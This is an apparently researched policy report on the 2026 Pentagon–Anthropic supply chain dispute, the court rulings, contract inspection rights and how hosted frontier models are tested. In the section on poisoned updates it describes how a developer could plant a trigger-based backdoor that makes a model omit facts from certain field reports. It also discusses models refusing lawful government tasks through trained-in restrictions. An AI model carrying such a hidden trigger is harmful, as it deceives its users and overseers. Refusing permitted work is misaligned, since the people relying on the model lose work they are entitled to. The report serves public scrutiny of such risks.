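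Ramasamy works for Anthropic, which had a great deal of money at stake. But the department and its contractors run the systems and could have produced evidence of a connection or an account if one existed, and they did not. Michael told the court that the department was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, and the government never claimed that the audit had found wrongdoing. This is good evidence that Anthropic had no kill switch for the copies of Claude already installed.

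Anthropic might have been able to delay operations by non-technical means. In his memorandum, Michael accused the company of seeking "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said he was referring to a December 4, 2025 meeting at which, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its red lines. If commanders followed such a rule, an operation could be delayed when Anthropic didn't answer the call, although Claude would still respond to prompts. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policies.

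The companies running Claude were the ones that could switch it off. A host can stop its servers or revoke an account, and an integrator can remove a model from its application. Cloud companies also sometimes retire old models from their commercial services, and an agency that rents an endpoint then has to move. A developer might get a model withdrawn indirectly by ending its agreement with the host, if the agreement allows that. Lin's finding about Anthropic does not cover Amazon or Palantir, so it does not rule out that a vendor could have shut Claude down.

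### From an off switch to a poisoned update

The government soon changed its argument. In a March 17 declaration, Michael still thought it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. In his March 24 declaration, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk in model updates. By summary judgment, the government's lawyers were telling Lin that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". They said the concern was "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" to suit its own moral and policy judgments.

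Lin treated the shift as a sign that the stated reasons were a pretext. Michael may instead have misunderstood the technology and then learned better. Lin wrote that Anthropic could readily have cleared up the misunderstanding if the department had raised its concerns with the company beforehand. A misunderstanding would explain the first memorandum, but not why the designation stayed in place after the government gave up its main justification.

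The newer claim is harder to dismiss on technical grounds, because a model can contain hidden behavior even if it never changes after delivery. A developer could train a model to summarize field reports accurately unless they mention a certain kind of operation, and in those cases to leave out important facts. The installed model would not need a connection to the developer to do this. But the developer would have to choose the trigger before delivery and could not cancel it later. It also could not control when the behavior occurred unless it got the trigger phrase into documents that analysts give to the model. A poisoned update would therefore give Anthropic much less control than a kill switch.

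Lin's answer rested mostly on a lack of evidence. The department tests each new model before deploying it, and the government offered nothing to show that the existing tests would miss such a fault. Whether they would is a separate technical question. The government also gave no reason to think Anthropic would attempt sabotage. Lin added that many defense technology vendors could try to hide unwanted functions in an update. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its remaining argument was that Anthropic in particular could not be trusted.

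Besides sabotage, the government worried about what Lawfare called "undisclosed guardrails" that Anthropic might build into its products to put its private view of morality into effect. Every commercial developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and Anthropic publishes the principles it trains Claude to follow. A future Claude might refuse a lawful military task because Anthropic had openly trained it to be cautious, without intending to harm the military. The two courts disagreed on whether that should count as a supply chain risk.

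### Two rulings under two statutes

The Pentagon used two laws against Anthropic that define supply chain risk differently. Under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, the risk must come from "an adversary" who might sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce unwanted functions into it or otherwise subvert it. Under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, the risk can come from "any person", and the acts that count include manipulating a product so as to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how it works. A company that openly builds limits into its product is unlikely to be an "adversary", but it does meet the "any person" requirement of § 4713.

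Lin, in San Francisco, decided the § 3252 case on August 27, 2026. She read the statute as aimed at covert acts and hacks, not at open disagreement over contract terms, and held that Anthropic did not fit the definition. She found it undisputed that the company lacked access to the installed copies. She reasoned that the department controls when it deploys future models, so the danger from them could not be urgent enough to justify acting without warning the company first. Lin also faulted the procedure, because Hegseth had not shown that he considered less drastic measures and Michael had written the risk assessment, a job the department's regulations assign to the under secretary for intelligence. She ruled that the government had also violated the Constitution by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech and denying it due process.

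Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute had filed a brief supporting the government in the appeals court. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he argued that Lin's ruling gave too little weight to the operational uncertainty that arises when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". His objection still applies despite the finding about access, since a commander who needs a task done may not care whether a model refuses because someone in California intervened or because it was trained to refuse a year earlier.

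The § 4713 case went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the judges refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued, weighing the risk of financial harm to one company against interference with military procurement "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. At oral argument on May 19, Judge Gregory Katsas told Anthropic's lawyer that, even setting aside the worry about a real-time kill switch, the department still had a concern because "the model is unpredictable". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) also reports that Katsas saw little difference between considering the current Claude and considering the one the military would need three months later, since AI would be "totally different"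 by then. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, suggested that the main issue was trust.

On September 25 the court ruled for the government, two to one. Katsas's majority opinion first summarizes the evidence for a risk. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these have stopped the model from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". A dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation had also left the department uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed. None of these reasons depends on Anthropic being able to reach an installed copy. The majority also rejected the constitutional claims, holding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation, and had given the company prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

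Much depended on the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that Congress meant to guard against hostile states and other bad actors. The majority gave the word a neutral meaning, roughly to arrange, operate or control something skillfully, so that the test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented on this point. In Henderson's reading, Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department finds unreasonable. The quotations come from CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by a trade association that backed Anthropic in the case. (Clearinghouse has Henderson's position the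 wrong way round in its summary.)

The two courts also drew different conclusions from similar evidence. Lin described one case of a model refusing government prompts, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and saw no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with Anthropic's fix. In Lin's account, the dispute over the military operation amounted to a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor, after which chief executive Dario Amodei told the department that the company had no objection. Lin did not think either incident pointed to sabotage. The majority in Washington did not require bad intent, and it treated trained-in refusals and doubts about permitted uses as evidence of risk in themselves.

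The majority was right that a refusal can harm a user even if no one meant it as sabotage. But its reading of "manipulate" is very broad. All the leading commercial models refuse some requests because of their training, so their developers could meet much of the same definition. The Secretary's judgment that excluding them isn't necessary would protect them, but that judgment could change if they had a dispute with the department.

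On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with Lin's, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, since it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal in the California case.

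### Who can supply the next version?

The department controls installation, so it can refuse an update, but this control doesn't help it get one. If it distrusts a new Claude model, it is technically able to keep the old one running. The old model's knowledge will become increasingly out of date, though, and other users, including adversaries, may get better models in the meantime. Lin was right that Anthropic could not force a bad model into service, but Katsas was also right that the military would soon want a new one.

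A host with Claude's weights and the training software could fine-tune its installed copy if its contract with Anthropic allowed it. Fine-tuning might correct a habit such as overstating certainty, but it would not produce the next generation of Claude, which requires Anthropic's data, methods and researchers, as well as a great deal of computing power.

The government could also try to force a vendor to cooperate. At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth warned that he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private companies' production for national defense, to make Anthropic provide Claude without its restrictions. He instead designated the company a supply chain risk. Lin remarked that the two ideas contradict each other, since one treats Anthropic as essential and the other treats it as a threat. It would be easy to check whether a company had obeyed an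 order to hand over an existing model, but much harder to tell whether a company forced to train a new one had done its best work.

In the end, Anthropic did not withhold anything. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Hegseth ended the relationship but directed the company to keep providing its services for up to six months. Even so, in April 2026 Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Anthropic's new Mythos model. At about the same time, according to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was beginning to deploy Mythos. The agency would have had little reason to do this if it already had a permanent, working copy of everything it needed from Anthropic.

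The Pentagon's practical remedy was to change developers, and by Michael's account the move was nearly complete about six and a half months after Hegseth's announcement. This suggests that the military can do without any particular developer if it has time to switch, though it still needs some developer to train its next model. Switching also creates more work for evaluators than an ordinary update does, because they can infer little from their Claude results about how Grok or ChatGPT will behave.

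### OpenAI, Google and xAI

Inference does not change a language model's weights, so Claude, Grok and ChatGPT do not learn from prompts on a classified server. But Lin's findings about access, shutdown and control over timing cover only Anthropic's arrangements.

Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on its classified cloud, so the host is separate from the developer, as it was for Claude. GPT-4o joined GPT-4 on the top-secret cloud within about eight months of GPT-4o's public release. An agency that rents an endpoint may have less say over updates than the Pentagon had over Claude, since the host could replace the model for all its customers at once. At Los Alamos, where the laboratory's own supercomputer runs o3, someone would presumably have to carry in a replacement by hand, as reportedly happened with the original weights.

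Michael's first worry is more plausible when the developer is also the host. If SpaceX, which owns xAI, runs the Pentagon's classified Grok on its own servers, the same company can train the model, install it and switch it off. Google is in a similar position if its own staff operate the machines that run Gemini, but not if it installs the hardware at an air-gapped site and leaves the customer in charge.

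The government acknowledged that it depends on xAI for new versions when it sought to have the gas-turbine lawsuit against the company dismissed. An agency that runs a model with published weights is less dependent because it can keep the weights, retrain the model and decide when to install the result. It would still rely on the original developer, or another one, for a next-generation model.

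## What do the contracts and procurement rules let the government inspect?

A right to use Claude or ChatGPT for "all lawful purposes" does not let a tester open the weight file, record activations or read the developer's unpublished test results. There is little sign that the Pentagon asked for any of this access in 2026, but the government has redacted the parts of the contracts where such a right would be most likely to appear.

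### "Any lawful use"

The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9 is the clearest statement of what the Pentagon wanted. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who signed it, wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also told CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, to get the department the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and to make this a primary criterion for buying them.

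None of this would give a tester access to anything beyond the endpoint. The closest passage, on modular design, requires program managers who buy AI to insist on documented interfaces that would let another company connect its software without the main contractor's help. This makes it easier to replace one model with another, but a well-documented endpoint would meet the requirement without revealing anything about the model behind it.

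Slow, thorough testing fits poorly with the strategy. Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers", and he created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. He considered moving too slowly more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't behave as their users intend. He did order benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days, but such benchmarks normally require only the ability to send prompts and read replies.

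The contract terms that have become public also cover how the system may be used, not what testers may examine. OpenAI published parts of its February 27 agreement, which The Intercept (2026) dismissed in March as "only snippets". The excerpts in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* let the department use the system for "all lawful purposes", with some limits. The two sides soon added wording, quoted in Axios' *Scoop*, that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from brokers.

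Google's agreement seems to follow the same pattern. It gives the company no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. A Google spokesperson said the company provides "API access to our commercial models, including on Google infrastructure". If this press statement accurately reflects the contract, the Pentagon bought access to an endpoint. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* also mentions a term about Google's safety settings and filters "at the government's request", but the government could request a change to a filter without seeing how it works.

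If either side gained a right to monitor the other, it may have been OpenAI. The company says it runs the safety software around its models in this deployment and updates the classifiers, smaller models that screen prompts and replies, so that it can verify that the department respects the agreed limits. OpenAI also promised to send engineers with security clearances and keep cleared safety researchers "in the loop". It has not explained how this would work behind an air gap. A classifier can run inside an enclave, but OpenAI would learn the results only if its cleared staff saw them or the department passed them on. Anthropic had no such access to the risk scores in Claude Gov.

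### The papers released in September 2026

On July 6, before the public had seen any of the contracts, Senator Elizabeth Warren requested the full terms of all eight agreements that the Pentagon had announced in May and asked whether they were identical. Warren (2026) complained that earlier requests had brought no details beyond the permission for all "lawful operational use". She also asked what internal testing the department does to compare the "accuracy and soundness" of different companies' models. Her letter set a deadline of July 20 but cited no law requiring the department to answer. She did not ask whether the department may examine the models it tests, though the full terms would show that.

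The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. They cover the July 2025 prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, along with later amendments. Only OpenAI's February 27 amendment concerns deployment on classified networks. In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent papers from the other companies, so the release leaves out the terms that matter most to anyone evaluating Gemini or Grok inside a classified enclave.

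All four 2025 agreements have an "information sharing" provision. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, the companies agreed to advise the department on its AI strategy and to give briefings on "frontier AI model performance", case studies "or" projections of future trends. A briefing gives an evaluator only the developer's own account of a model, which is the lowest level of access. The "or" weakens the promise further, because a company could arguably keep it by discussing only future trends. However, under a separate item, the companies promise presentations at technical meetings on topics that include model performance.

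The department could also give the companies benchmark datasets for its own uses, and briefings on its missions and the threats it faces. This could help a developer improve a model for military work, but it could also make the tests less reliable, since a developer that trains on a benchmark will get a better score even if the model is no better at the job.

The companies also owed the department "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" to help it understand the risks of "subsequent near-term frontier AI models or features" and avoid strategic surprise. The forecasts therefore cover future models, not the copy already in use. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. She is right, but a developer also knows things about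 its next model that nobody else does, so its forecasts are useful. However, the quoted clauses give the department no way to check them.

OpenAI's contract documents list testing as work for the company to deliver. One version of the contract includes "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). Both parties say this version was a draft and deny that its wording about "minimal refusal rates" was kept. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that it was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. This dispute matters less for testing than for refusals, because the same testing heading appears in the February 27 amendment, although the government redacted everything under it. The heading shows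 that OpenAI owed some kind of testing work, but not whether government staff take part, what access they have or whether they see the raw results.

The February 27 amendment also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. Judging by its title, the section could contain an inspection right, but it could just as well cover human supervision of the model's outputs or the checks on the department's conduct that OpenAI says it can carry out. The Intercept found no such section in the papers from Google and xAI, but those papers did not include the companies' classified-network agreements, so OpenAI may not be the only company that accepted oversight.

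A readable clause in the same amendment lets OpenAI place its engineers with combatant commands and other military units to help them install and use the system. These engineers could probably tell a tester such things as which version is running and how the endpoint is configured. But they work for OpenAI, and helping the units use the system is a different job from helping them find its faults.

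None of the clauses that The Intercept quotes or describes mentions model weights, source code, an audit or testing by anyone independent of the vendor. This is some evidence that the contracts don't cover these things, but it isn't conclusive. The articles quote only a small part of the 400 pages and are mostly about surveillance and weapons. The government has also redacted the descriptions of several new deliverables in later versions of the contracts, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

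### What the default rules give a tester

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, argues in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) that contracts between the Pentagon and technology companies increasingly set the rules for military AI, in place of laws and regulations. So if the negotiators didn't address inspection, a tester has to rely on the standard procurement rules.

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), to which the Pentagon adds its own supplement, the DFARS. The Pentagon has been rewriting the DFARS, and the new text took effect on February 1, 2026 through "class deviations", orders that replace the old rules until formal rulemaking is complete, as the law firm Wiley explains in *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations*. The Department of Defense's *DoD RFO Deviation Part 27* contains the new text on patents, data and copyrights. The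 older rules, described next, were in force when the four companies signed in July 2025. Later contracts may have different wording.

Under those rules, the Pentagon bought commercial software on the license terms that the vendor offered the public, as long as the terms were consistent with federal law and met the users' needs. It could not require a vendor to supply technical information that the vendor did not normally give the public. Developers of closed models don't give the public their weights, so a test office whose agency bought such a model on standard terms would have had no claim to them. The one exception was information documenting changes made to the software at government expense. If the government paid to adapt a model for military use, an agency could require documentation of what the developer changed, which would be valuable to an evaluator but would not include the model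 itself.

Software developed specially for the government came under a different rule, which based the government's rights on who had paid for the development. If the government had paid for everything, it got unlimited rights to use, copy and disclose the software. If the costs were shared, it could normally use the software for government purposes but not commercial ones. If the company had paid for everything, the government got only restricted rights, which let it run the software, keep backups and modify it within limits. The company usually kept ownership in all three cases. For example, Toh and Mullins (2026) point out in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that Palantir owns the Maven Smart System and licenses it to the military, although taxpayers' money went into developing it.

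Private investors paid for most of the training of today's frontier models, so the government would probably get only restricted rights in the original weights, even if a contracting officer treated the model as noncommercial. The government might get broader rights in later changes that it funded, if anyone could separate them from the original weights. That is easy when the changes are in a separate adapter file, but much harder when the developer has retrained the whole model, because privately and publicly funded training have both altered the same weights.

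The procurement rules also don't make clear whether model weights count as computer software or as a database. The defense definition of computer software covers source code, algorithms and related material, but excludes databases. Weights are a file of learned numbers, with some features of both. Naming the weights in the contract would avoid this ambiguity.

The government's rights cover only what it may do with material it has. A separate part of the contract lists what the vendor must deliver, so an agency could have broad rights in a weight file but never receive it because nobody ordered it.

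In 2006, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Army and Air Force lacked technical data rights they needed for their plans to maintain systems such as the C-17 and F-22 aircraft. The lawyer Roland Trope recounts this history in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026), his analysis of the Pentagon's August 2025 guide to intellectual property in AI programs. He explains that the Pentagon needs a license from the developer to maintain or upgrade an AI system. It usually asks for the data needed to operate, maintain and install equipment and to train its users, which does not normally include a right to make upgrades. That data would also be a poor basis for white-box testing, because a tester at an endpoint can examine only text, whereas an aircraft mechanic can measure a part even without drawings.

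The older version of the defense cloud clause required a cloud contractor to give the government physical access to any facility holding government data, and access to the staff who worked on the contract, for audits, investigations and inspections. It also required access to "government data", which the government had created or obtained in the course of its business, and "government-related data", which the contractor had created or obtained by storing, processing or communicating government data.

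If an analyst pastes a field report into an application and asks for a summary, the report is government data. The summary and the server's log of the request would very likely fall under one of the two definitions, so an inspector could demand them. The inspector could also enter the data center where the model's weights are stored. But the clause excluded a contractor's software and algorithms unless they applied only to the government's data, so it would not have let the inspector examine a model that the developer also sells to banks and law firms.

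A government variant is a less clear case. If a host fine-tuned a model on an agency's classified reports, the agency could argue that the new weights came from processing its data and that nobody else uses them. The vendor would answer that nearly all of the weights' content was there before the fine-tuning. The clause was written before large language models were in common use, and its definitions do not resolve this disagreement.

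The audit clause belonged to DFARS Part 239, which the Department of Defense has also reissued. *DoD RFO Deviation Part 39* carries out an executive order under which procurement rules should contain only what statute requires or is "essential to sound procurement". Anyone who wants to rely on the audit language should therefore check whether the particular contract includes it.

### How far an other transaction agreement can depart from the defaults

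The 2025 frontier AI awards were other transaction agreements, which are outside the FAR. The commercial software rule, the data-rights categories and the cloud clause do not apply to these agreements automatically, but the parties can include them, with or without changes. The agreements are also exempt from disclosure on USASpending.gov, the government's main public spending site, according to Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*.

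This freedom could have helped evaluators, because the Pentagon could have asked for a copy of the weights, or for permission to run its own analysis code on them, without fitting the request into categories designed for older software. But the companies could have refused, and no standard clause would have applied instead. The public documents don't show whether anyone raised the matter.

The law that authorizes the agreements, 10 U.S.C. § 4022, has long required prototype agreements that provide for more than $5 million in payments to let the head of the GAO examine the parties' records, with some exceptions. It is unclear whether OpenAI's agreement exceeds that threshold. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial database entry for the agreement, lists its potential value as $1,999,999, while CDAO announced a ceiling of $200 million. Even if the agreement exceeds $5 million, auditors use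 such clauses to check costs and performance, and a file of model weights probably isn't a record of either.

The same entry shows that the department has extended the agreement's end date by a year, to June 15, 2027. The parties have amended the agreement several times and could add an inspection right the same way, if OpenAI agreed.

### Rules still in draft

Outside the Pentagon, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing programs across the federal government, has drafted a standard AI clause, 552.239-7001. It would cover data rights, disclosure, security and performance standards, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). The clause was still a proposal in April 2026. GSA had planned to include it in an update of its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts,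 according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*.

The draft has the same emphasis as the Pentagon's strategy. Vendors would have to make their AI available "for any lawful government purpose", according to Jacobin's *Trump’s Latest AI Contract Clause Scraps Crucial Safeguards* (2026). The disclosure duties could give testers better documents, which would help agencies that now get only marketing material. But the Pentagon's frontier AI deals are separate agreements, so a clause in GSA's catalogue contracts would not change them.

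Executive Order 14409 provides for classified benchmarking and for selecting "trusted partners". A proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists would have the Pentagon name federally funded research centers as outside assessors of the standards for evaluating frontier AI. This would address Khlaaf's complaint that companies report on themselves, because the centers don't sell the models. It remains a proposal, and assessing the standards would not automatically give the centers access to any model's weights.

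### A test office asks for the weights

Suppose a Pentagon test office finds that a commercial model on a secret cloud keeps changing "possible" to "confirmed" in its summaries. The office has measured how often this happens by prompting the model. It now wants to look for the cause in the model's activations, so it asks the cloud company for a copy of the weights.

At least three agreements affect the request: one between the department and the developer, one between the department and the host, and a private one between the developer and the host. If an integrator such as Palantir supplies the application, there are more. The test office probably hasn't signed any of them.

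| What the office could cite | What it could get | Why the host could still refuse the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The January 2026 AI strategy | Support inside the department for open interfaces and fast updates | It is an order to the department's own staff and does not bind a company |
| The department's agreement with the developer | Briefings, risk forecasts and whatever the testing deliverables include | The host may not be a party, and no public clause promises the weights |
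| The cloud clause, if the host's contract has it | Prompts, replies, logs, interviews with staff and entry to the building | In its older form it left out software that the vendor also uses for other customers |
| The software license | Use of the endpoint on the agreed terms | A right to use the service does not normally include a copy of the model |
| GSA's draft clause | Nothing while it is a draft | It is not in the contract |

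The host's best reason to refuse to hand over the weights is its agreement with the developer. A cloud company that handed over a developer's weights without permission would risk a lawsuit and losing its business with every other developer. It may also be unable to tell the test office exactly what the agreement forbids, because the terms are confidential. The developer could give a simpler reason for refusing, which is that it never sold the weights.

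The office's request might also be refused within the government. Only a contracting officer, or an agreements officer in the case of an other transaction, can change what a vendor owes the government, so a tester who writes to the host directly can only make a request. The office would also need an authorized system to hold the weights, since permission to run the model in one enclave does not cover a copy on a test bench. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board might speed up that authorization, but it can waive only the department's own requirements, not a company's property rights.

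A contracting officer who thought the contract already covered the weights would have more leverage under the standard disputes clause. The clause, which Trope discusses in connection with Google's work on Maven, requires a contractor to keep working and comply with the officer's decision while the two sides argue about it. Commercial contracts seldom include such a duty. However, a contractor does not have to obey a demand far outside the scope of the original bargain, and a company that sold access to an endpoint would say that handing over the model is such a demand. An other transaction agreement may not include the disputes clause at all.

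The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation has a much stronger claim to inspect a model's weights if the government already has them. 10 U.S.C. § 139 gives the director a right to records and data "in the Department of Defense" that the job requires. If an agency had loaded the model onto machines it rented, the director could argue that this right covered the weight file. The cloud company would have little say over access, and the remaining obstacle would be any limit on analysis in the developer's license. If the file were in the host's own account, as in Amazon's commercial Bedrock service, the host would say that the department did not have it.

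The government might not use a right to inspect models even if it had one. In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Khlaaf noted that the department had recently cut the director's office in half. White-box testing takes engineers, processors and time, and a smaller office would struggle to finish it before the next model arrived on the 30-day schedule.

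## Who tests the hosted models, and what do the tests consist of?

The visible contract terms give the government little right to look inside a model, but people test these models before soldiers and analysts rely on them. Only Claude's testing process is public in any detail.

### The tests of Claude

According to Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, cloud companies and the Pentagon tested the security of each new Claude model before the Pentagon approved it for operational use. They also gave the model realistic prompts and compared its replies with "model baselines" and human responses. Lin does not define the baselines, but they are most likely replies to the same prompts from an earlier Claude or a competing model.

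Suppose the evaluators give a new Claude 500 field reports to summarize, and it changes "possible" to "confirmed" in 12 of them. The previous Claude did so in 20, and human analysts in 15. The new model made the fewest errors, but if the two Claude runs are independent samples, the difference between them is 1.6 percentage points with a standard error of 1.1, which could be due to chance. With 5,000 reports and the same error rates, the difference would almost certainly not be due to chance. Lin's order doesn't specify the number of prompts or the score a model needs to pass, so an outsider can't tell how small a fault the tests would catch.

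Evaluations like this need only black-box access, the second rung of the ladder. The security tests may have gone further, for example by scanning the delivered files for malicious code, but Lin does not describe them. If the weights were on a cloud company's servers, its engineers could physically have done more than send prompts, though the company's agreement with Anthropic may have forbidden it.

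Lin describes the outside testers as "third-party cloud providers" in the main account and as the department's prime contractors in a footnote. Amazon fits the first description, while Palantir fits the second better because it sold the department software with Claude inside. Either way, the tests were independent of Anthropic, which neither ran nor supervised them. The testers may still have had a financial interest in seeing Claude approved, because companies earn money from hosting or reselling it.

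All of this comes from Ramasamy's declaration for Anthropic. His company does not conduct the tests and cannot see the prompts, so he presumably knew about them mainly from the feedback. The outline is still reliable, because the department's staff could have corrected him and the government instead cited his description when it asked Lin to rule in its favor. Lin used the declaration only as background, which she needed because the official record behind the supply chain designation contained nothing about the department's ability to test Claude.

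The record doesn't contain a test result either. If evaluators had caught Claude behaving suspiciously, the government would have had good reason to tell the court. The government's one outside study was a vendor's preliminary due diligence report, dated two days after Hegseth's ultimatum, and Lin found no evidence in it of the risks that the department alleged. Ramasamy stated that, apart from the argument over usage restrictions, Anthropic "only ever received positive feedback about Claude's performance" from its government customers. That feedback may have come from satisfied users, though, who don't necessarily check the summaries they like.

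A test could also have narrowed the dispute over autonomous weapons. Anthropic told the department it had concluded from training and testing Claude that the model could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably. The claim is partly empirical, and evaluators could examine it with simulated engagements that have known right answers. Lin's order describes no such test by either side.

### The Pentagon's test offices

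Lin does not name the offices that did the department's share of the testing. Four kinds of defense body have some authority over it.

| Body | Part in testing | What it can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) | Buys frontier models under the 2025 agreements and publishes guidance on testing AI | Whatever each agreement lists as a deliverable |
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Oversees realistic testing of major programs and reports to Congress | Records and data the department already holds, and adequate test plans for the programs it oversees |
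| Service test units, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command | Try out systems with the kind of people who will use them | What the program's test plan and contract provide for |
| Authorizing officials | Accept or refuse the security risk of running a system | More evidence, or fixes, before they sign |

CDAO has more commercial leverage than the others. Anthropic described its July 2025 award as a two-year prototype agreement. Under the law on such agreements, a company that wins one competitively and completes the prototype successfully can receive a production contract without a new competition. The government has to decide whether the prototype succeeded, which gives CDAO a reason to test the model and a way to press the company for data. The criteria for judging success are not public for the frontier models.

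Since August 2025, CDAO has reported to Under Secretary Emil Michael, who is also responsible for getting new technology into use. An evaluator there who wanted to delay a model for another month of testing would be asking an office ordered to deploy new models within 30 days of release.

CDAO has published figures for at least one test of language models. In January 2025 it announced that more than 200 clinicians and health analysts had tried three well-known models on two tasks, summarizing clinical notes and answering questions as a medical chatbot. They reported more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases. The announcement did not name the models. It also did not give the number of attempts, so readers can't calculate an error rate or tell whether the models failed often or the testers were thorough. The exercise concerned military medicine, not models on classified networks.

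Congress created the operational test office in 1983 so that the people judging a weapon would not report to the people buying it. In a memorandum of May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive). He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere in the department and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. His first argument has some merit, because the services have their own test units. But those units belong to the services that want the equipment, and the director's office was there to check them.

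The director may never have had to approve a test plan for a hosted model. That duty applies to major acquisition programs, and a single award with a ceiling of $200 million is too small to qualify automatically. The director can add a program to the list, but a staff of 46, who also oversee tests of ships, aircraft and missiles, would then have to find people who can evaluate a language model.

Service test units normally test complete systems, so they would be more likely to test Maven with a model inside it, which is what a commander will use, than the model alone.

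The services can also be secretive about generative AI when the work is unclassified. In a contract recorded in December 2023, the Air Force Research Laboratory paid $109,490 to Ask Sage, which supplies generative AI to other parts of the department. When reporters requested documents about the contract, the laboratory released many pages that were completely blacked out, according to 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages*. So even if the Pentagon ran more of its tests on unclassified networks, the public might not learn the results.

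Authorizing officials have the simplest power, because a system cannot lawfully run on their network without their signature. Accreditation covers security, not the quality of a model's answers, but an official worried about a model's behavior could also ask for evidence about that and refuse to sign without it. A host that did not want to lose the customer might then agree to tests the contract did not require.

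None of these bodies has published a test result for a frontier model running on a classified network.

### What officials have said about OpenAI, Google and xAI

Of the four companies that received CDAO's 2025 awards, only Anthropic has had its Pentagon testing described in court. The process may have been the same for the others, since the department had no obvious reason to create a separate one for Claude, but no official has confirmed this. Neither Michael's September 2026 remarks about ChatGPT and Grok nor the redacted testing terms in OpenAI's contract show whether the process was the same.

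More is known about Grok, because reports of an unfavorable review leaked. In *Letter to Hegseth re Grok in classified systems*, dated March 15, 2026, Warren asked about reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence and protects military networks, had "conducted a classified review" of Grok. *Pentagon Clears Musk's Grok for Classified Use Despite Safety Warnings*, a summary of press reports by the news aggregator Particle.news, says the NSA carried out the review in 2024 and judged Grok a higher security risk than Claude. It also says the General Services Administration (GSA) found that biased data or outside meddling could easily sway Grok.

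GSA runs USAi, a site where federal employees can try different models. GSA officials had kept Grok off the site, largely over safety concerns, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026). They were then told to display xAI's logo there, and did so without making Grok available. GSA's administrator, Ed Forst, took the concerns to the White House. Chief of staff Susie Wiles called xAI, which replied that it had a separate platform for government and was working on safety fixes. The Pentagon agreed to use Grok on classified systems despite the concerns.

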